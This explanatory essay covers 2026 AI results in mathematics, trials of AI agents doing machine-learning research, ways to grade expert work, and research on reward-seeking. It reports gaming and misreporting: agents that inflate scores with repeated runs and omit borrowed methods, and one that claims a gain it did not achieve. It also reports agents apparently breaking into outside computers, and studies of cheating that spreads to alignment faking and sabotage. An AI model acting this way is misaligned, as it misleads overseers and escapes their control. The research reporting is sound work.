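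OpenAI began its search after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was pursuing the route through an outside force, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose it within days. He had been putting his drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says that when he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them, the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not say whether it had trained on the drafts. He also says that the company at first described very little human input, and that its staff's larger role came out only during a call. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

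OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI also said prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and points out that its own Euler result concerns a fluid without one.

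Buckmaster's argument about the choice of route is weaker than it first appears, because versions C and D are part of the official problem and OpenAI assigned groups of agents to them. But the rumour probably still helped by giving OpenAI a good reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem. Researchers seldom know whether a famous problem is within reach, and a report that somebody has just solved it suggests that it is.

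In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao reports a further proof, which Buckmaster and Alpöge released on November 20. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. The pair relied heavily on AI, and their proof has a version that a computer can check. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's because the fluid has to produce the breakdown by its own motion.

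### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula's estimate is off by only 38,263. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than √x, and for a trillion it guarantees an error below about 1.1 million. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found also covers a more general hypothesis, which gives similar guarantees for primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

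Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he chose the direction of the proof. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a repeated zero at each solution of an equation. Such a function can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of solutions. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, since finding them requires something like differentiation.

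Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, where an operation called a theta lift could replace a repeated zero. Claude then proposed a chain of about √X such lifts for a calculation covering the numbers up to X. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. The work took about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). How much computation Claude used is not known.

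The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked it and describes the process in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel, the small central program that decides whether each step is valid. Finally, he ran a second, independently written kernel in case Lean's own contained a mistake. It checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results that the theorems depend on. None of the checks produced an error.

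Four days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves exactly the same statements, and six different kernels accepted it.

### Proofs that people do not yet understand

When Alpöge announced the proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it. Reading the original code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. An automatic translation into ordinary mathematical language came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean files. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from AI models from three companies. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages, but its proof of the hypothesis still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

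Readers can be sure that such a theorem is true as long as they understand its statement, which is usually short. For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein's site displays five theorems in Lean and explains why they express the intended claims. Other projects have left this check to AI. In November both companies also released Lean proofs of a conjecture about the difficulty of calculating with polynomials. VentureBeat reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, the match between the formal statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers".

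A proof also usually explains why a theorem is true and gives other mathematicians ideas they can use. A proof that nobody understands does neither, though this may be temporary. Chan and colleagues' five-page solution to 3SUM came soon after the first solution. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis greatly, and Sernau's version had already shortened the code within a week. The first proof a system finds may therefore be a poor guide to how difficult the subject is for people.

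These long proofs are convincing only because a program can check them. Medicine and law have no such program, so experts in those fields would be right to ignore an equally long argument from a model until someone could follow the reasoning.

### How often the systems fail

The four results show that AI systems can solve problems that experts had failed to solve, but they do not show how often the systems succeed. A company could publish the same ten solutions whether it had attempted ten problems or a thousand. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

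Published costs have the same weakness. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's whole Millennium effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. The table uses the same price for the successful searches. The models were internal, so their real costs may be quite different.

| Result | Output tokens | Cost at this price |
|---|---|---|
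| 3-SAT (Anthropic) | 14 million | $700 |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 16 million | $800 |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

Anthropic's model refuted a central hypothesis of computer science for $700, which would be very little to pay an expert for the same result. That figure leaves out any failed attempts at other problems. If the model made a thousand similar attempts at other famous problems without solving any, the real cost of the success was about $700,000. OpenAI's figures include some of its failures, since 170 billion of its 300 billion tokens went to other problems. Its agents worked on all the open Millennium problems but solved only Navier–Stokes.

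In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Most of the published results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

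Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release, which covered 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved (about 6% of all attempts) and reported solving special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% had a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which suggests that such a rate depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

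*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is the best published record of failures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. From the 652 still open, he chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult, and stated them as 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

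A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at about $10,000 per solution, including the cost of failed attempts. Four other models solved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but exhaust its budget while writing it in Lean.

The researchers then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. The table includes the original run.

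| Erdős problem | Completed attempts | Solutions | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | |

The model solved a problem in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%, but its success rate varied widely between problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would be practically impossible if every attempt had a 7% chance of success. It could solve a few open problems reliably and most not at all. Its 172 failed attempts at the unsolved problems suggest that its average success rate on them was below about 2%, so a few more attempts at each would probably have added little. In total, the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing.

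Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The first n powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, form such a set, and the largest is 2^(n−1). In 1931 Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because the percentage can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

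These rates go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's problems by October 29, all of which had been open in August.

### Who chose the problem and the approach

VentureBeat argues that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This fairly describes the Riemann proof, in which Alpöge chose both the problem and the route. It fits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result less well, because the staff chose the problem and directed the search but left the agents to devise the construction. It does not fit the 3SUM result, where the model abandoned its assigned problem after finding a more important one. Anthropic states that there was no human input in the 3-SAT result, which covers the approach, but someone presumably chose to have the model work on a famous hypothesis.

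Famous problems are also easy to choose, because their importance is already clear, earlier researchers have recorded which methods fail, and their statements are precise enough to write in Lean. Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only the ability to answer his questions. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. A long proof contains many intermediate statements, so a system that finds such a proof without help must have some of this skill. But none of the four results tests whether a system can pose a question that mathematicians will still care about in fifty years.

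Researchers cannot always tell where an approach came from. Vassilevska Williams argues that models draw on the whole field's ideas at once and do not retain a record of who had them. The 3SUM algorithm combined an unusual use of Coppersmith's method with conversions that other researchers had developed over many years. The claim that the algorithm had no human input is accurate for the session that produced it, but the model had learned from decades of human work on the same problem.

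## Trials on work whose quality is hard to check

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came with proofs that a program could check, but most expert work can't be checked that way. A specialist may need weeks to decide whether a research paper is any good, and philosophers have disagreed about some questions for centuries. Two trials in 2026 tested AI agents on machine-learning research. Experiments in this field give measurable results, but researchers still have to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In both trials, the agents fell well short of what human researchers had achieved on the same problem.

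### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for training a model after it has learned to predict text. The trial compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or one graphics processor running for 125 days. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

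Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of that improvement.

On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from changes that the task's rules didn't allow. When Epoch left out that part and compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model reported one.

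Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance differences. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored well by chance. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups gave long explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate, but they had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating research.

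Newer models came out before Epoch finished the study. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with new ones.

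The trial covered only one invention, which Epoch chose because it had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. So although the models did not match a good published discovery, the trial doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human examiners instead of a score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

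One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for graphics processors, and full internet access. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

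| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-change paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

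The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a human researcher might have started again.

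A copy of the model reviewed each finished draft, seeing nothing else, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, noted that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one.

Unlike the models in Epoch's trial, these agents did not exaggerate. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. This may be because the models in Epoch's trial had to raise a number, whereas a conference paper can honestly report a failure.

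Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, in case their own software had been the problem. Sol did better in finding a real dataset that had changed over time, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the examiners knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These biases could easily affect a borderline decision, but probably not two clear rejections for faults the AI reviewers also found. More seriously, the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately restricted Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same restriction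 applied in Epoch's trial, it may partly explain why Fable 5 did so badly there.

### Substitutes for a verifier

Developers who want to train models for such work have to find some other source of feedback. Yang and colleagues arrange the options on a ladder of five levels, according to how much people still contribute during training:

- L0: people judge each answer.
- L1: people put their judgements into something reusable, such as a reward model or a list of criteria, which then scores many answers.
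- L2: the reward no longer depends on human evaluation. It may come from agreement among the model's answers, for example, or from the results of its actions.
- L3: the system also creates its own tasks and practice environments.
- L4: the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. This level is an ideal that Yang and colleagues use to complete the scheme.

A higher level means that humans do less of the work, but it doesn't mean that the system is better or more reliable. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. At L4, the model and its judge could adapt to each other and seem to improve while performance on any outside test stagnates or declines.

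Even L0 is unreliable when experts disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them, and a new round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances.

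**Written criteria.** Epoch tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work, using a list of criteria for each task. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with about as much background information as a new employee and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the organisation would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

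A calculation helps explain the difference. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting them all, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real criteria are not independent, and some are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

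Training on such a list could therefore teach a model to meet the easy criteria and neglect the difficult ones. A list also rewards only what its author thought to include. That matters little for routine work, but it matters more for discoveries, because an expert who could write down everything that makes a discovery valuable would already understand it. Epoch dropped one routine task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 succeeds so often on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

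**Models as judges.** The AI reviewers in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious. For example, both groups objected that the personas agent had chosen convenient character traits to study. But the AI reviews listed serious faults beside many minor ones, so the agents treated all the faults as equally important. The agents' own reviewer also tended to call the papers "weak rejects", a milder verdict than the experts gave.

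Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports despite harsher verdicts from other reviewers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which used the same tool to assess AI-written papers, concludes that nobody should trust the tool on its own.

The stricter AI reviewers may not be good judges either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. Such a reviewer would be useless for training, because a model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same verdict. A proper test would check whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

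**Agreement among attempts.** Developers can reward the answer that a model gives most often. This is practical when the answer is a number, but no two research plans or legal arguments are identical, so another model has to decide which ones agree. Rewarding agreement also inherently favours conventional answers. If six of ten attempts defend the standard view and one offers an original argument that is correct, training rewards the standard view and makes the original argument even rarer.

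**Consequences in the world.** Work can be judged by its results, such as whether a forecast comes true or a new training method improves a model. These results depend less on opinion than the other substitutes do. But they may take years, and a simulation that gives quicker results may differ from the world in ways that a model learns to exploit. A good result can also come from chance, as in the repeated runs of Epoch's trial.

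An AI system can collect real data from an experiment and still misinterpret them. In one of Epoch's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

### Are the results mediocre or conventional?

For many purposes, a familiar idea carried out better than ever before is enough. In January 2026 an AI system improved a small program used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human versions. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the engineers who had set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The essay contrasts such improvements with deeper human contributions, such as Muon,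 a new optimization method that cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. In the AlphaFold task, however, the AI system had a precise measure of speed to guide it.

Agents that choose their own research questions seem to produce more ordinary work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated them at or just below workshop standard and below main conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. These marks are weak evidence because nobody compared them with human decisions. People described the research area in one or two sentences, and the kind of research varied with that description, so the questions were partly a human choice.

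In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the personas paper received 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, but only 1 for clarity. These grades suggest a different weakness, more in how the agent tested and explained its ideas than in the ideas themselves.

None of these studies tested the same model before and after training, so none can show that training made the model's work more conventional. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where Yue and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers after reinforcement learning. Less variety may not matter for a problem with one right answer, but it could be a serious loss in design or philosophy.

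Training on average approval could have the same effect. Suppose ten judges each give a safe essay 7 out of 10. Five of them give a bolder essay 10, and the other five give it 3. The bolder essay averages 6.5, so the safe one wins, even though half the judges thought the bolder one was perfect. A model trained on such averages will learn to write the safe essay. Developers could reduce this effect by rewarding an essay for its best marks instead of its average, but they would then also reward essays that appeal to a few eccentric judges.

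In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the AI commentator Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers. From this single request, it made a video with a twist ending. He thought the video showed creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert. This is one person's opinion of one piece of work, but it counts against the idea that models can only produce dull work without exact instructions. Mollick adds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In a separate test, Hong found that the model did not meet Epoch's standard for employees.

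### Whether AI can become good at philosophy

Philosophy is an extreme case because nobody can run an experiment to settle most of its questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% or so chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger thinks AI would likely at least get closer to those answers than people do, and rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students.

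The main argument is an analogy with people. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not for philosophy, yet they seem to know things that no test can confirm, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. If people gained this ability as a by-product of general intelligence, AI might too, and developers could also aim for the ability directly. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick.

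The analogy is more convincing for questions on which nearly everyone agrees than for those that divide experts. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability, but many philosophers reject that answer. If the best philosophers still disagree after reasoning about a question, machines that reason similarly might disagree too. The essay accepts that careful reflection may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, so that someone who starts from false assumptions remains wrong.

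It also considers whether a system needs consciousness to understand some questions, such as why pain is bad. It argues that models can learn human intuitions from text, and that people could build conscious AI if necessary.

One of its plans assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognize than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, which would grade the next generation, and so on. Each generation would have to recognize work slightly better than its own.

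Mistakes could accumulate from one generation of systems to the next, as they can in a long chain of reasoning, because no outside result would correct them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of systems and trusting the conclusions they converge on. But systems that learned from the same books could converge on the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

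The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan, in which developers would train several highly capable systems with different rules for forming beliefs. For example, some might give more weight to intuition and others to simpler theories. The developers would then find out which rules worked best on questions with known answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to the systems that used them.

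This test would at least rule out ways of reasoning that fail on questions whose answers people can check. But two systems could do equally well at physics and forecasting and still disagree about how far to trust moral intuitions, and the test could not show which was right. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, success in ethics might depend on having the right intuitions to begin with.

### What would count as success

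Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy or wisdom is the lack of a good definition of either. Without one, nobody has clear guidance on how to do philosophy well or how to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. The essay won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy.

Ruthenis proposes that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding a new set of concepts that divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. Physics, economics and psychology all began this way. In a tentative mathematical version, L₁ to Lₙ are detailed facts about a system and H is a summary in the new concepts. A good summary makes the details approximately independent of one another:

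P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

When a spinning gear's speed and material are unknown, examining one fragment of it reveals a lot about the others. Once both are known, examining a fragment reveals almost nothing more about the others, so those two concepts summarize the gear well.

Good concepts should also work on new cases. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but some metals gain weight when they burn, so phlogiston had to have negative weight in metals and positive weight in other materials. Researchers could test an AI system's new concepts for biology or economics in the same way. The test seems harder to apply to a moral question, such as whether to save five people by killing one. Two moral theories can both summarize people's judgements well and still give opposite advice. The definition may therefore help automate the part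 of philosophy that creates new sciences but still leave ethics without a verifier.

### AI intellectuals and wise machines

A more modest proposal is to build "AI intellectuals", systems that give careful advice on broad questions of strategy. Its supporters argue that respected commentators and forecasters mostly work from public information, and that their conclusions are as hard to check as a machine's. An AI system might not have to be very good to improve on them. People could test it on forecasts, or change one fact in a question and see whether the advice changed sensibly. They could also start with limited uses and extend their trust gradually, as they have with driverless cars.

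This argument is strongest where advice depends on predictions. Advice on a decision that governments face only once is harder to test, because nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. One suggestion is to have the most trusted AI system of ten years from now grade today's advice, and to have forecasters predict that grade. Developers could use the predicted grade immediately, but it would measure what forecasters expect the future grade to be. If the future system were biased, forecasters would score well by predicting its biases.

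Wisdom is harder to define. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) treats it as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. Some are rules of thumb, and others are forms of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), such as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge or noticing that a rule does not fit the situation. The paper argues that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them safer and better at explaining themselves. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had this weakness. They had sensible ideas and accurate criticism but did not recognize when to start again.

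*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* defines wisdom differently, as the ability to form good views by intuition. It compares this to the network in AlphaGo that suggests promising moves but can't explain them. People often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards. The essay concludes that early advanced systems should reason in steps that people can check, while people continue to rely on their own moral intuitions. It argues for a "Peter Singer AI", named after the philosopher known for working out the consequences of shared moral beliefs, over a "Dalai Lama AI", which might have excellent insights but reasoning that nobody could follow. Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* takes nearly the opposite view, suggesting that AI companies should perhaps pursue rapid growth in wisdom instead of intelligence.

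Part of this disagreement is only about what "wise" means. A system that can detect when its methods are unreliable would be wise by the first definition, and could still show its reasoning. The rest is about whether to accept good judgement that nobody can explain. Checkable reasoning is safer, but it limits the system's advice to conclusions people can follow, so on some questions it would do no better than they do. People could judge unexplained advice only by how similar advice had turned out before, and they would have no such record for a new kind of decision.

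## Evidence that such training can produce harmful systems

Training that rewards results can teach a system to do its work well or only to satisfy whatever grades it. The difference matters when people can't fully check the work. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some models learned only to satisfy the grader, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers, apparently to find out how a program was scoring them.

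### How a model can learn to seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is a more general tendency than reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour. A model that always skips difficult software tests may have learned only that one hack, whereas a reward-seeking model would look for whatever raised its score, even in a task it had never seen.

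Reinforcement learning can produce both correct reasoning and cheating because it reinforces whatever came before a reward. Suppose one of the tests for a programming task expects a wrong answer, and a model makes 16 attempts. Fifteen solve the problem correctly and fail that test. In the other, the model spots the mistake and writes code that gives the wrong answer the test expects. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the cheating attempt gets an advantage (A) of about +3.9 and each honest attempt about −0.26. Training reinforces the cheat as strongly as it would a correct proof found in only one of 16 attempts.

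On most tasks the grader is right, so a model that tries to do what its developers intend earns the same reward as one that tries to please the grader. On the few tasks where the grader is wrong, training favours the model that tries to please it. Højmark and colleagues mention older systems that learned the wrong behaviour in a similar way. One agent was rewarded in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

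That agent earned reward without having a concept of reward, and language models may not need one either. The argument therefore shows that reward-seeking could arise, but only experiments can determine whether it does.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported an experiment with programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. They first used invented documents or instructions to teach a model ways to cheat, then trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to accept its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people, and trying to sabotage software, including the experiment's own code.

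The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. Safety training may therefore hide a problem in the situations it covers and leave it in place elsewhere.

Because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, the experiment does not show how often a model would find such methods by itself. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this using four kinds of task, each with a deliberate loophole. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

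*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to imitate examples of cheating that did little harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to carry over.

### Siding with the grader

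Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wanted to know whether a model would behave differently if it held different beliefs about its grader. They could not simply tell it what the grader preferred, because a capable model might recognize this as a test. Instead, they trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is

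R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(users want f, grader wants the opposite)

where f is a style, such as double quotation marks, and R is the share of the model's programs that use it. A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows users scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. The conflict is essential. When the researchers gave models only one party's preference, the models often inferred that the others shared it.

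The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

They then examined four saved versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, from a single training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with the wishes of users or the company's leadership, or with (fictional) European law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

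A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing |
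|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents did little to make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior more, and it then kept its promise nine times out of ten. This shows that the model can be honest when it thinks honesty will score well, which a developer could find encouraging, but users need it to be honest when nobody is grading it or when the grader is wrong.

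The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It does not describe OpenAI's released version of o3, which had safety training. Training on thousands of invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. However, the method gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat. On one test of programming style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

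A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's likelihood of cheating depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points, whereas a crude habit would not depend on such beliefs.

### Whether more varied training makes it worse

A developer who wants a system to surpass experts in many fields has to train it on many kinds of task. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls this framework Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in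 many settings, such as seeking reward.

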